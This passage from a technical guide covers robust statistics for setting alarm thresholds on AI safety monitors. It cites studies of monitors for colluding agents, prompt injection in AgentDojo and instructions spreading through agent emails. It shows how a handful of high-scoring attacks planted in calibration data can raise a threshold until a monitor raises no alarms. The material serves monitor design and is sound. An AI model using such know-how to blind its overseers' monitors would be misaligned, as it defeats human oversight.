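The interquartile range is the distance between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. Rousseeuw and Croux proposed Sn and Qn in 1993 as alternatives to the MAD. Sn is the median of every score's median distance to the other scores, multiplied by 1.1926. Qn is the value about a quarter of the way up the sorted list of distances between all pairs of scores, multiplied by 2.2219. In the running example, Qn is 0.022 with or without the 0.95, before correction for small samples.

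The MAD's 37% efficiency matters only through its effect on the precision of the threshold. With 1,000 independent, normally distributed scores as spread out as the nine ordinary ones, a threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations has a standard error of 0.0012, compared with 0.0019 for one at the median plus three scaled MADs. The second threshold would need about 2,500 scores to match the precision of the first. Replacing the MAD with Qn would reduce that to 1,280, and also replacing the median with Huber's estimator would reduce it to about 1,190.

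A single score of 1.00 among a thousand moved the mean-based threshold by 0.056, roughly 80 times the precision lost by switching to the median and MAD. Harmless examples are usually easy to collect for a monitor with real traffic, so it can use more of them to make up for the MAD's lower precision. When a person has to read each example, Qn is the better choice because it needs fewer examples for the same precision.

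These figures assume normal data, and the ranking can reverse when tails are heavy. Bickel and Lehmann's *Descriptive Statistics for Nonparametric Models II. Location* compared three classes of estimates of the centre. Only trimmed means and some related weighted quantiles were both robust and reasonably efficient relative to the mean for every distribution. With 10% of scores trimmed from each end, the efficiency is at least (1 − 0.2)², or 64%. The winsorized mean has no such minimum, because it puts a tenth of its weight on a single score at each end.

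The figures also assume that scores are independent, but scores for messages from a few long conversations are not. A thousand messages from twenty conversations may provide little more information than twenty independent scores. González Cázares and Jaramillo Gil (2026), in *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics*, warn that the MAD and the Rousseeuw–Croux estimators can give unstable estimates of spread when the data are strongly dependent, heavy-tailed or in several clusters.

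### When most scores are equal

Suppose a language model rates 1,000 harmless items from 0 to 10 in whole numbers. It gives 600 of them a 0, 200 a 1, 120 a 2, 50 a 3, and 30 a 4 or higher. The median is 0, and since more than half of the scores equal the median, the MAD is 0 too. The threshold is then 0, and the 40% of harmless items that score above it raise an alarm. A program that computes robust z-scores will divide by zero. If its programmer has added a tiny constant to prevent that, an item rated 1 may get a z-score in the millions.

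Breakdown toward zero is called implosion, and it can happen without an attack or error. *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (2026) proves that its method finds sufficiently extreme outliers, but only if the MADs stay away from zero.

Language models tend to use fewer distinct ratings than the scale allows. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the quality of 15,406 chatbot answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and between 75% and 99.6% of the ratings were multiples of five. If every rating is a multiple of five, the MAD of a large set moves in steps of five, or occasionally 2.5. A step of five changes the scaled MAD by 7.4 and the threshold by 22 points.

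Some models hardly vary their ratings. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, asked models to rate work samples on a nine-point scale. Llama-3.3-70B gave different ratings to only 5.1% of the pairs that human workers had rated differently. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models rated solutions to mathematics problems from 1 to 10, and their ratings clustered near 10. These models rated quality, not danger, but if a monitor's ratings varied as little, their MAD would be zero or close to it.

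Qn can fail before the MAD does, because it is zero once more than about a quarter of all pairs are tied, even if no single value has a majority. For example, if 40% of scores are 1, 30% are 2, 20% are 3 and 10% are 4, the MAD is 1, but Qn is 0 because 30% of the pairs are tied. On the five-point scale that Gondara and colleagues tested, the chance of a tie between two random answers was 24%, 26% and 30% for the three models, so Qn would have been zero for two of them. On the 100-point scale it was 10% to 14%, too low to make Qn zero.

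The best fix is to get finer scores. The operator can average the possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to them, or average the ratings from several runs, instead of using the single rating the model writes. If neither is possible, the operator can set a minimum spread in advance, such as one step of the scale. In the example above, this gives a threshold of 3 and false alarms on 3% of the items. A minimum spread is a crude fix, and for ratings this coarse it may be simpler to choose the threshold by counting how many harmless items score above each value.

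### When harmless scores are skewed

Harmless scores usually cluster near zero and thin out slowly towards the top, so a rule that uses one measure of spread for both sides of the median underestimates how far ordinary scores reach upwards. When this happens, the flagged items all lie on the high side and make up far more than the 0.13% expected under a normal distribution.

The exponential distribution with a mean of 0.04, used earlier for the influence function, shows how large the error can be. The distribution includes no attacks or errors, and the thresholds are those a very large calibration set would give.

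| Rule | Threshold | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 0.160 | 1.8% |
| Median + 3 scaled MADs | 0.113 | 5.9% |
| Median + 3 Qn | 0.104 | 7.3% |
| Median + 3 scaled MADs of the upper half only | 0.151 | 2.3% |
| Median + 3 scaled MADs, on cube roots of the scores | 0.273 | 0.11% |
| Median + 3 scaled MADs, on logarithms of the scores | 0.840 | Almost none |

On this clean data, the robust rules do worse than the fragile one. Qn doesn't help because its scaling factor of 2.2219 still comes from the normal distribution, although NIST rightly notes that Qn itself doesn't assume symmetry.

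Using separate spreads means computing the MAD from only the scores above the median. This cuts the false alarms by more than half but lowers the breakdown point. If all the bad scores are high, they make up half of the scores above the median once they reach a quarter of the data. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe a related adjustment to the boxplot, a chart that marks points far outside the middle half of the data as possible outliers. The adjusted version uses a robust measure of skewness to move its limits.

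Transforming the scores can work better, but the choice of transformation matters a lot. Cube roots make exponential data nearly normal, so the rule flags 0.11% of items, close to the intended rate. Logarithms overcorrect, stretching out the lowest scores and inflating the MAD. The resulting threshold is 0.84, so an item scoring 0.80 would pass. An operator can plot the transformed scores against a normal distribution and look mainly at the upper end, since a good fit in the middle doesn't make up for a poor one there.

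Published multipliers also depend on whether the MAD includes the scaling constant. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) includes the constant and flags values more than three MADs from the median. *BitFlipScope* (2025), which looks for hardware faults in language models, leaves it out and uses five MADs, equal to about 3.4 standard deviations on normally distributed data. An operator who combines the multiplier of three from the first with the unscaled MAD from the second gets a threshold only about two standard deviations above the median, which flags about 2.2% of normally distributed data.

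### When harmless traffic has two groups

A robust estimate describes the majority of scores. If a fifth of harmless traffic comes from security researchers, whose questions score around 0.30, and the rest resembles the nine ordinary scores, then a threshold at the median plus three scaled MADs is 0.114 and flags all the researchers' questions. A threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations is 0.41 and flags none of them, but only because their scores inflate the standard deviation. This higher threshold would also miss an attack that scores 0.35.

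Groups like this also occur with real monitors. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested monitors on simulated committees of three to eight AI agents, some of which had secret instructions to steer the vote. The harmless cases included agents who coordinated honestly in private and agents who received the secret instructions but refused to follow them. One detector, rebuilt from a published description, flagged 19% of the agents with no special instructions, 76% of the honest coordinators and 85% of the refusers. Treating the last two groups as outliers would be a mistake, because they are the harmless agents that the detector most often wrongly flags.

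The median is also unstable when the groups are about the same size. If the researchers' share of traffic in the example grew from 45% to 55%, the median would rise from 0.064 to 0.279 even though no individual score had changed.

Trimming has a version of this problem. Stigler (1973), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the Trimmed Mean*, showed that the usual normal approximation fails when the cut falls in a gap between groups, which can severely bias inferences. Suppose the researchers make up 10% of traffic and the operator trims 10% from each end of a sample of 1,000. If the sample contains 90 of their questions, trimming removes them all, but if it contains 110, ten remain and raise the trimmed mean by about 0.003, six times its normal standard error. Stigler suggested reducing the weights gradually instead of dropping them to zero at a cut.

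Two humps in the histogram are a sign that the scores come from more than one group, as are flagged items that share a topic, a language or a prompt template. The operator can then compute a centre and spread for each group. This is only safe if the monitor can tell the groups apart by something a user can't simply declare, because attackers will claim to be security researchers if that is enough to get a higher threshold.

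### When the trimmed items are attacks

Estimates of the typical score and normal spread should exclude real attacks, but someone still has to investigate those attacks, and trimming can delete them before anyone has looked.

The same trade-off appears in astronomy. *Comparative performance of selected variability detection techniques in photometric time series* (2016) notes that the MAD is as insensitive to rare real changes as it is to errors. Its example is a double star that shines steadily except when one star briefly eclipses the other. A median and MAD computed over an agent's own actions would be similarly insensitive to one act of sabotage among a hundred ordinary steps.

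A 10% trim always removes 10% of the items from each end, so the number removed doesn't indicate whether anything is wrong. A cut-off in scaled MADs removes a varying number, and a sudden rise in that number is a reason to investigate. With either method, the operator should keep a list of the removed items and have someone read it, starting with the highest scores. It is a bad sign if several of them come from the same account or agent.

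Trimming also makes the spread look too small. Trimming 10% from each end of normally distributed scores leaves a standard deviation 0.66 times the true one. A threshold set three of these smaller standard deviations above the mean flags 2.4% of harmless items instead of 0.13%. An operator who trims should rescale the standard deviation, or use the MAD or Qn on the untrimmed scores.

### Where a robust version would enter a real monitor

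Mohsin and Rahman's monitor reads each agent's internal activity with a probe and converts the probe's output s into z = (s − μ₀)/σ₀, where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of s over messages from harmless episodes. A z of 3 is supposed to mean three standard deviations above a normal message. A robust version would replace μ₀ with a median and σ₀ with a scaled MAD or Qn.

Some of the harmless messages may well be mislabelled. An automatic audit found that in 23.8% of the episodes with refusers, those agents appeared to side with the colluders' option. If all of these were labelling errors, they would make up about 71 of the 1,900 harmless episodes, or just under 4%, which a median and MAD can easily withstand.

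Switching to robust estimates of μ₀ and σ₀ would not change which episodes trigger the monitor's simplest alarm. That alarm compares the highest z-score among the agents with a threshold set separately from the ranked scores of harmless calibration episodes. Changing μ₀ or σ₀ shifts and rescales every score and the threshold together, so the same episodes raise an alarm. Robust estimates would still help a person reading the z-scores. They would also affect the variant that models harmless and colluding agents' scores as two bell curves, because an inflated spread there changes which agents look suspicious.

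By contrast, the monitor in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) computes a mean and standard deviation for each of several thousand coordinates of an agent's internal activity, using only trusted runs, and averages the distances over all the coordinates. One extreme value in a trusted run can inflate the standard deviation of its coordinate, which then counts for less in every later score. Robust estimates could therefore change which runs raise an alarm. They would also need a minimum spread, because a coordinate that is almost always constant has a MAD near zero and could dominate the average.

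### No guarantee about false alarms

A robust centre and spread alone do not guarantee any false alarm rate. That rate depends on the upper tail of the harmless scores, and the median and MAD resist outliers because they barely use the tail. For the same median and MAD, the share of harmless items above the median plus three scaled MADs can be anything from zero to one half. It reaches one half if half of the scores lie close together below the median and the other half lie far above it.

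By Cantelli's inequality, at most 10% of any distribution can lie three or more standard deviations above its mean. This bound is far too loose to be useful for a monitor, and it requires the true mean and standard deviation of the harmless traffic, which a contaminated calibration set doesn't provide. However, an operator who switches from the mean and standard deviation to robust estimates loses even this weak guarantee.

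The same z-score threshold can also give a different false alarm rate when the traffic changes. Mohsin and Rahman set up their monitor on committee votes, with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, and applied it unchanged to agents reviewing code. They also did the reverse. The false alarm rate was 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other, although the monitor still ranked colluding groups above harmless ones almost perfectly.

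## Setting an alarm threshold for a low false alarm rate

An operator who needs a particular false alarm rate can set the threshold by counting calibration scores, without estimating their centre or spread. With 1,000 scores and a target of 1%, the operator sets the threshold at the eleventh largest score, so that ten scores, or 1%, lie above it. Counting works for any distribution, including the skewed ones that caused problems with the median and MAD.

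A threshold set at the eleventh largest of about 1,000 scores is an order statistic, meaning the value at a given rank. The median is also an order statistic, but it has about 500 scores on either side, while this threshold has only ten above it. The threshold therefore depends on a handful of the highest scores, which are the most likely to be errors or undetected attacks.

### Ten outliers and eleven

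Suppose some of the 1,000 scores are outliers at 1.00. If there are ten or fewer, the threshold, which is the eleventh largest score, is still an ordinary harmless item's score, but higher than it should be. If there are eleven, the threshold is 1.00, and no item can exceed it.

The harmless scores in the table follow the exponential distribution with a mean of 0.04. The harmful test items again have scores spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.55. All figures are averages over many possible calibration sets.

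| Outliers at 1.00 | Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.182 | 1.10% | 74% |
| 1 | 0.186 | 1.00% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.208 | 0.60% | 68% |
| 9 | 0.259 | 0.20% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.299 | 0.10% | 50% |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |

(The first false alarm rate is 1.10% and not 1% because a new harmless item is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 gaps around the sorted scores, and eleven of those gaps lie above the threshold.)

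The first outlier hardly changes the threshold set by counting, the tenth changes it a lot, and the eleventh raises it enough to switch the monitor off. On the same data, a threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations would rise from 0.16 to 0.36 with ten outliers and to 0.37 with eleven, so it does worse than counting at ten but far better at eleven. Counting limits the effect of an outlier's size, as the influence function showed, but it gives no protection once there are too many outliers.

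A stricter target tolerates fewer outliers. For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the second largest of the 1,000 scores, so two outliers are enough to push it too high for the monitor to raise alarms.

### How contamination changes the false alarm rate

The same effect can be written as a formula for large calibration sets. Let α be the target rate and ε the contamination. The operator picks the threshold t that a share α of the whole set exceeds. That share is made up of harmless and contaminating scores:

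(1 − ε) · (share of harmless scores above t) + ε · (share of contaminating scores above t) = α

Call the second share s. The true false alarm rate is then

(α − εs) / (1 − ε)

If all the contaminating scores are high, s is 1 and the true false alarm rate falls to (α − ε)/(1 − ε). With a 1% target and 0.5% contamination, the true rate is about 0.5%. It reaches zero when ε equals α, and if ε is larger than α, the threshold lies among the contaminating scores.

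If the outliers are all low, s is 0 and the rate rises only to α/(1 − ε). Contamination of 5% then raises a 1% rate to 1.05%, and doubling the rate would take 50% contamination. Low outliers were a serious problem for averages of logits, but they barely affect a threshold set by counting down from the highest score.

Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, proved that these two cases are the worst possible. They studied prediction intervals, whose width depends on a high quantile of past errors, just as an alarm threshold depends on a high quantile of harmless scores. If scores have no upper limit, the quantile stays finite as long as ε is below α but can become arbitrarily large once ε reaches α. A 1% threshold therefore has a breakdown point of 1%, compared with 50% for the median.

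The review of 300 random items described for the stress test cannot rule out contamination of that size, even if it finds no attacks.

#### Conservative is not the same as safe

Much of the theory of contaminated calibration sets comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use ranks in a calibration set to give error guarantees without assuming any shape for the distribution. The methods assume that calibration data and new data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* that the standard method keeps its promised coverage with any share of large outliers, although the prediction sets get wider. This guarantee does not extend to small outliers.

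An operator should read "valid but conservative" under contamination as a warning about the detection rate, because a conservative method can set the alarm threshold so high that the monitor misses attacks. The equivalent error in forecasting is a prediction interval that is too wide, which is only a nuisance.

If the contamination consists of real attacks, s is the share of them that the monitor scores above the threshold. Attacks in the calibration set therefore do more harm to a monitor that separates attacks well than to a poor one.

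Some bounds on excess false alarms are much more useful than others at low rates. The simplest bound from Clarkson and colleagues allows the error rate to exceed its target by up to ε, so a 1% target with 5% contamination could mean 6% false alarms. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out that an added term can be a substantial increase when the target is very low, and they give a multiplicative bound for contaminated data. That bound corresponds to the factor 1/(1 − ε) above and limits the rate to 1.05% in this example. An operator who wants to keep the rate at α can aim for α(1 − ε) instead, which is 0.95% here. Zhang and colleagues show that no weaker correction works in every case. But this correction raises the threshold, so it makes the loss of detection slightly worse if the contaminating scores are high.

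### A threshold with a certificate

The formulas above describe very large sets, but in a real set, chance also affects the threshold. Even with 1,000 clean scores, a threshold set at the eleventh largest score has a 58% chance of an actual false alarm rate above 1%, and that rate could plausibly be as high as 1.7%.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies a stricter rule to monitors that read an agent's internal activity. The rule sets the threshold at the r-th largest of m harmless calibration scores, so the false alarm rate is the share of all harmless traffic that scores higher. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the shares above each of the m scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold has the r-th smallest share, which follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution. The operator chooses the largest r for which the 95% quantile of this distribution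 is no higher than the target rate. At least 95% of calibration sets will then give a threshold that meets the target.

The case r = 1, where the threshold is the largest score, needs only a line of algebra. The threshold is too low if none of the m scores falls in the top α of harmless traffic, which has probability (1 − α)^m. For this to be at most 5%, the set needs

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

This gives a minimum of 59 harmless units for a 5% target and 299 for a 1% target. With fewer, even the largest score does not qualify as a threshold. Gao's rule then abstains by setting the threshold to infinity and reporting that none is available. The results should not present the lack of false alarms as an achievement, because an infinite threshold prevents all alarms.

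A threshold at the largest score has an obvious weakness, because one high outlier determines it. The second largest score tolerates one outlier, at the price of a bigger set. It is too low if at most one of the m scores falls in the top α, which has probability

(1 − α)^m + mα(1 − α)^(m−1)

For a 5% target, this drops below 5% at m = 93. The next table continues the calculation.

| Threshold | High outliers it withstands | Units for a 5% target | Units for a 1% target |
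|---|---|---|---|
| Largest score | 0 | 59 | 299 |
| Second largest | 1 | 93 | 473 |
| Third largest | 2 | 124 | 628 |
| Fifth largest | 4 | 181 | 913 |

Going from 59 to 93 units is a worthwhile precaution when harmless examples are easy to collect. The certificate still holds with high outliers, since they can only raise the threshold. Low outliers reduce the number of real harmless units, so if one of the 59 is a false zero, the confidence drops from 95.2% to 94.9%.

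Ties do not invalidate the certificate either, provided that only scores strictly above the threshold raise an alarm. They can make the rule overly conservative, though, because coarse ratings leave few thresholds to choose from.

Whether the units are independent matters much more. Ten attempts at the same task are not independent, so Gao counts them as one unit. That unit gets the highest of the ten scores, since each attempt is another chance for a false alarm.

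#### An average guarantee or a confident one

A less demanding rule promises only that the false alarm rate meets the target on average over possible calibration sets. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a rule of each kind. Conformal risk control, the average version, picks the lowest threshold for which

(alarms in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

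One method computes an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate at each possible threshold and picks the lowest threshold whose bound is at or below the target. The table compares three ways to set a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate using 1,000 independent scores from harmless examples.

| Rule | Threshold | Average false alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
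| Count 1% of the set | 11th largest | 1.10% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 10th largest | 1.00% | 46% |
| Beta rule at 95% confidence | 5th largest | 0.50% | 3% |

The Beta rule gives more confidence but is less robust to outliers. Its threshold here, the fifth largest score, withstands four high outliers, while the average rule's threshold, the tenth largest, withstands nine. The average rule also needs fewer scores for a 1% target, 99 compared with 299 for the Beta rule.

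In tests on step-by-step mathematics and on harmful conversations, both rules from Schirmer and colleagues kept false alarms within their guarantees. On the mathematics, the average rule detected more wrong solutions, as expected, because its threshold is less cautious. Both rules raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution, earlier than a more complex competing method. The scorer affected detection more than the choice of rule did. Detection was close to 100% on harmful text with a scorer trained for that data, but stayed below 80% on conversations in which testers had tried to provoke harmful answers. The target false alarm rates in one of the experiments ranged from 5% to 50%, so these results provide little evidence about thresholds for rates of 1% or below.

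### Four monitors under the certified rule

Gao applied the Beta rule to four prediction tasks, with targets of 5% and 10%. One monitor looked for high-stakes situations in users' messages, and another predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. The third predicted whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in the documents and tool results of AgentDojo, a test environment. The fourth predicted failures by an agent using business software in a browser.

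The AUROC, a common summary of a monitor's quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A coin flip would get 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. The monitors for all four tasks had a high AUROC, but their thresholds performed much less well.

| Monitor | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | Detected at 5% setting | Detected at 10% setting | False alarms at 10% setting |
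|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.96 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| AgentDojo, probe on last token | 100 | 0.80 | 2 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 19% |
| AgentDojo, probe on average over tokens | 100 | 0.92 | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 | 0% |
| Browser agent | 23 | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

The first two rows are for monitors that combine a probe with a model of the visible text. Before looking at these results, Gao set a requirement of 80% detection at both settings, and no monitor met it.

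A monitor can have an AUROC of 0.92 and still detect no attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. If 8% of harmless items score higher than every attack and the other 92% score lower than every attack, the AUROC is exactly 0.92. A threshold with 5% false alarms then lies within that top 8%, above all the attacks. This happens because the AUROC averages over all harmless items, while the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring ones.

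The AgentDojo result has two limits. Gao computed the 0.92 over single attempts but counted detections over cases of ten attempts, and the highest of ten harmless scores tends to be higher than a single one. The 38 harmful cases were also two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance, so Gao labels the evidence insufficient for approving a monitor. Still, zero detections in 38 cases make a true detection rate above roughly 9% unlikely.

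Each row has a different problem. The browser agent had only 23 harmless units, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% target, and more data would fix that. The refusal monitor had plenty of data, but at the 5% setting too many refusals scored in the same range as ordinary requests for any threshold to separate the two.

At the 10% setting, the last-token probe on AgentDojo had a certified upper bound of 8.9% on its false alarm rate, but 14 of the 75 harmless test cases (18.7%) raised an alarm. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more alarms would have been about 0.2%. The test tasks must have differed from the calibration tasks in some way that raised harmless scores. The bound is guaranteed only if there is no such mismatch, and an operator can detect one only by counting alarms on fresh harmless traffic.

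These monitors' thresholds could tolerate few outliers. For high-stakes messages at the 5% setting, the threshold was the largest of the 69 scores, so one mislabelled item with a very high score could have disabled the alarm. The refusal monitor's threshold was the twelfth largest of 372 scores, so it could have tolerated eleven such items.

Gao also tried training the refusal monitor specifically for false alarm rates from 0 to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Training the same way for the 5% setting lowered detection from 72% to 57%. This was an exploratory test on data Gao had already inspected, so it mainly shows that the monitor with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice at a low false alarm rate.

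### Conformal p-values with outliers in the reference set

Instead of a fixed threshold, some monitors give each new item a conformal p-value, computed from a reference set of n harmless scores:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The monitor flags the item if p is at most the target α. If the reference set is clean and comes from the same source as the harmless items, the monitor flags at most a share α of those items on average. With 1,000 reference scores and a 1% target, the threshold is the tenth largest score.

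In the formula, every reference score above the new item's score, outlier or not, adds 1/(n + 1) to the new item's p-value. An attack that scores higher than all 1,000 harmless items gets p = 0.1%. If ten of the reference items are earlier attacks that scored even higher, it gets p = 1.1% and the monitor does not flag it.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) proved in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that contamination lowers the false alarm rate whenever outliers score above the threshold more often than harmless items do. When all the outliers score above it, the paper's bound for large sets becomes the (α − ε)/(1 − ε) derived earlier. Bashari et al. then tested ways to recover the lost detections.

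In their main experiment, the harmless items were photographs from a standard collection, and the outliers were images from six other collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. A detector scored each image using features from a pre-trained neural network. The researchers put a known share of outliers into both the training data and the reference set, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. The results below are for 5% contamination and a 1% target false alarm rate.

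| Treatment of the reference set | False alarm rate | Detection rate, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the outliers in | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Remove the top 5% without looking | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label the top 50 and remove only the outliers | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Label 50 random items and use only the harmless ones | 0% | 0 |
| Remove every outlier (needs perfect knowledge) | 0.9% | 1.96 |

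In the first row, the contamination did less damage than it could have because the detector was weak. The 0.4% implies that only about an eighth of the outliers scored above the threshold. If all of them had received the highest scores, 5% contamination would have completely disabled a 1% threshold.

Blind trimming has by far the highest detection rate, but only because it raises many more alarms. An operator who can tolerate a 3.6% false alarm rate should set that target explicitly instead of reaching it by accident.

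Fifty random labels were useless for a 1% false alarm target. They provide at most 50 reference scores, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, and no score can reach 1%. Labeling the fifty highest scores instead recovered most of the benefit of perfect knowledge, and all of it when contamination was 1%.

#### Why blind trimming backfires

Suppose the set was clean all along. An operator removes the top share m of the scores as a precaution, and then sets the threshold so that a share α of the remaining scores exceeds it. The removed scores were harmless, and live traffic contains items like them, which all exceed the threshold too. The true false alarm rate is therefore

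m + α(1 − m)

which is close to α + m. Removing the top 1% before aiming for 1% gives 1.99%, almost twice the target. Removing 5% gives 5.95%.

The formula is the exact reverse of the one for contamination by high scores. Trimming the right amount undoes the damage only if the removed items are the outliers, and the operator cannot tell that from the scores. Bashari and colleagues found that blind trimming failed even with the true share of outliers, because the detector had given many harmless images the highest scores.

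Labelled trimming avoids the problem because harmless items stay in the set however suspicious they look. It also takes little work, because only the top ranks affect the threshold. For a 1% target with 1,000 scores, a reviewer who reads the 20 highest-scoring items has seen every item that could set the threshold, unless more than nine or ten of those 20 are attacks.

The proof from Bashari and colleagues requires that the number of labelled items be at most α(n + 1), which is only ten in this example. In their experiments, the method also kept false alarms at the target when more items were labelled. Outliers outside the labelled group remain in the set and make the threshold too high. Contaminated training data has the same effect, because it makes the detector worse at ranking outliers at the top. Wrong labels would be a more serious problem, since a reviewer who mistakes rare harmless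 items for attacks would remove them, as blind trimming does.

A few labels can also help monitors that learn only from safe data. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built such detectors from language models' internal activity by grouping safe inputs into clusters and measuring how far a new input lies from the nearest one. Unsafe inputs landed mostly in a few clusters. By labelling less than 1% of the data, they could adjust the scores for each cluster, which brought performance close to the best achievable.

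### Going beyond the data with a tail model

Counting n scores cannot give a threshold for a false alarm rate much lower than one in n. An operator who wants one false alarm in 10,000 needs 9,999 scores to guarantee that rate on average, and about 30,000 to guarantee it with high confidence. With only 1,000 scores, the operator has to assume a shape for the upper tail of the score distribution and extrapolate.

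Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations, supplies the shape. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(score > u + y, given that it is above u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. A negative ξ means that the tail ends at a finite point, ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a positive ξ gives a heavy tail in which very high scores are much less rare. If k of the n scores exceed u, the threshold for a false alarm rate α is

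t = u + (β/ξ) · [(k/(nα))^ξ − 1]

and for ξ = 0 this becomes u + β · ln(k/(nα)).

If 1,000 scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.04, about 50 of them exceed a u of 0.12. Those 50 exceed it by 0.04 on average, so β is 0.04. The threshold for one false alarm in 10,000 is then 0.12 + 0.04 · ln(500), or 0.37. The true value is also 0.37, because an exponential distribution fits the model exactly. Real scores will fit less well, and 1,000 scores are too few to check the fit at one in 10,000.

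The fit depends on the fifty highest scores, and most heavily on the highest of these. In the exponential version, β is the mean excess, so one outlier can shift it a lot, as with any mean. The next table shows the thresholds after one of the fifty scores becomes 1.00 while the other 49 keep the same average excess. The thresholds in the last column use values of β and ξ estimated by matching the mean and variance of the excesses.

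| Target false alarm rate | Clean fit | One outlier, exponential tail | One outlier, shape estimated too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 0.47 | 1.05 |

One outlier raises ξ from 0 to 0.40, which makes the tail look heavy and pushes the strictest threshold beyond the top of the scale. At the 1% target, where there is enough data to set the threshold by counting scores, the same outlier would move the eleventh largest score by only 0.004. Operators should therefore set the threshold by counting when they have enough data.

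A more robust way to estimate β is to divide the median excess by ln 2, because the median excess in an exponential tail is β · ln 2. With one outlier, the threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate then stays at about 0.28. This estimate needs about twice as many excesses for the same precision. If harmless traffic really has a heavy tail, the median does not reflect it, and the monitor will raise more false alarms than planned.

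Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, used tail models to limit the opposite error, missed positive cases such as cancers, where even one miss may be too many. The mathematics is the same with the two groups swapped. They note that rank-based methods reduce to taking the most extreme observed case when the target error rate is below 1/n. Their method starts from that case and adds a margin estimated from roughly the √n most extreme cases. They assume the tail is not heavy, because a heavy tail can require a margin so large that the classifier becomes useless.

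Their threshold is sensitive to wrong labels because it starts from the maximum. They tried starting from a quantile instead, but this missed more cases when the labels were right, so they returned to the maximum and recommend clean data. An operator of an AI monitor would face the same choice and could make the maximum safer by reading the highest-scoring items before setting the threshold.

A threshold set from a fitted tail also lacks the guarantee that counting provides. In *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, a paper that discusses alarms for machines under software control, Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) call such a threshold a fitted operating point, not a certified guarantee. They want any validation to account for the choice of u, dependence between scores, errors in the fit, and differences between calibration and live data.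 A tail model is reasonable for choosing a provisional threshold, which the operator then corrects as harmless traffic accumulates.

### When the highest harmless scores are genuine

The methods so far help when a few of the top scores do not belong in the calibration set, but sometimes all of them belong there. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public tool that monitors for instructions spreading from one AI agent to the next through emails. It measures how closely an agent's reply resembles the emails the agent has read, on the theory that a reply infected by a malicious email will copy its text.

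Xiao counted a reply as infected if it made two further agents in a row carry out the planted instruction, a harmless piece of arithmetic. Of 72 replies from the model gpt-6-luna, 19 met this test. At its default threshold of 0.5, the monitor caught 11 of the 19 but also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies.

To reduce false alarms, Xiao calibrated a new threshold on another 192 legitimate replies. The rule placed it just above the fourth highest score, which allowed up to three alarms, or just under 2%. There were none, so the four highest scores must have been tied. At this threshold, the monitor caught only 1 of the 19 infected replies. It also missed its false alarm target, flagging 15 of the 192 legitimate test replies, or 7.8%.

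The missed detections and the false alarms have different causes, as an earlier experiment by Xiao helps to show. In that experiment, the legitimate calibration and test replies came from the same request templates. The calibrated threshold, 0.99998 on a scale from 0 to 1, gave no false alarms on the test replies but detected none of 13 infected replies, while the default threshold detected 7. The high threshold therefore causes missed detections even when the tasks stay the same. False alarms appeared only in the experiment that tested on new templates and new email formats, which the calibration set did not represent. Xiao changed both at once, so we can't tell which mattered more.

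No robust estimator would have fixed this threshold. Half of the legitimate requests in the main experiment asked the agent to quote an email word for word or to reuse a template, so the replies closely resembled their source. These harmless replies score high, and there are so many of them that even a rule that withstands thirty outliers has to place the threshold above most of them to keep false alarms below 2%. Labelled trimming would correctly keep them all, while blind trimming would remove some and lower the threshold, and the monitor would then flag the same kind of reply on live traffic. At the default threshold, it had already flagged all 30 of the model's replies that reproduced a requested text in full.

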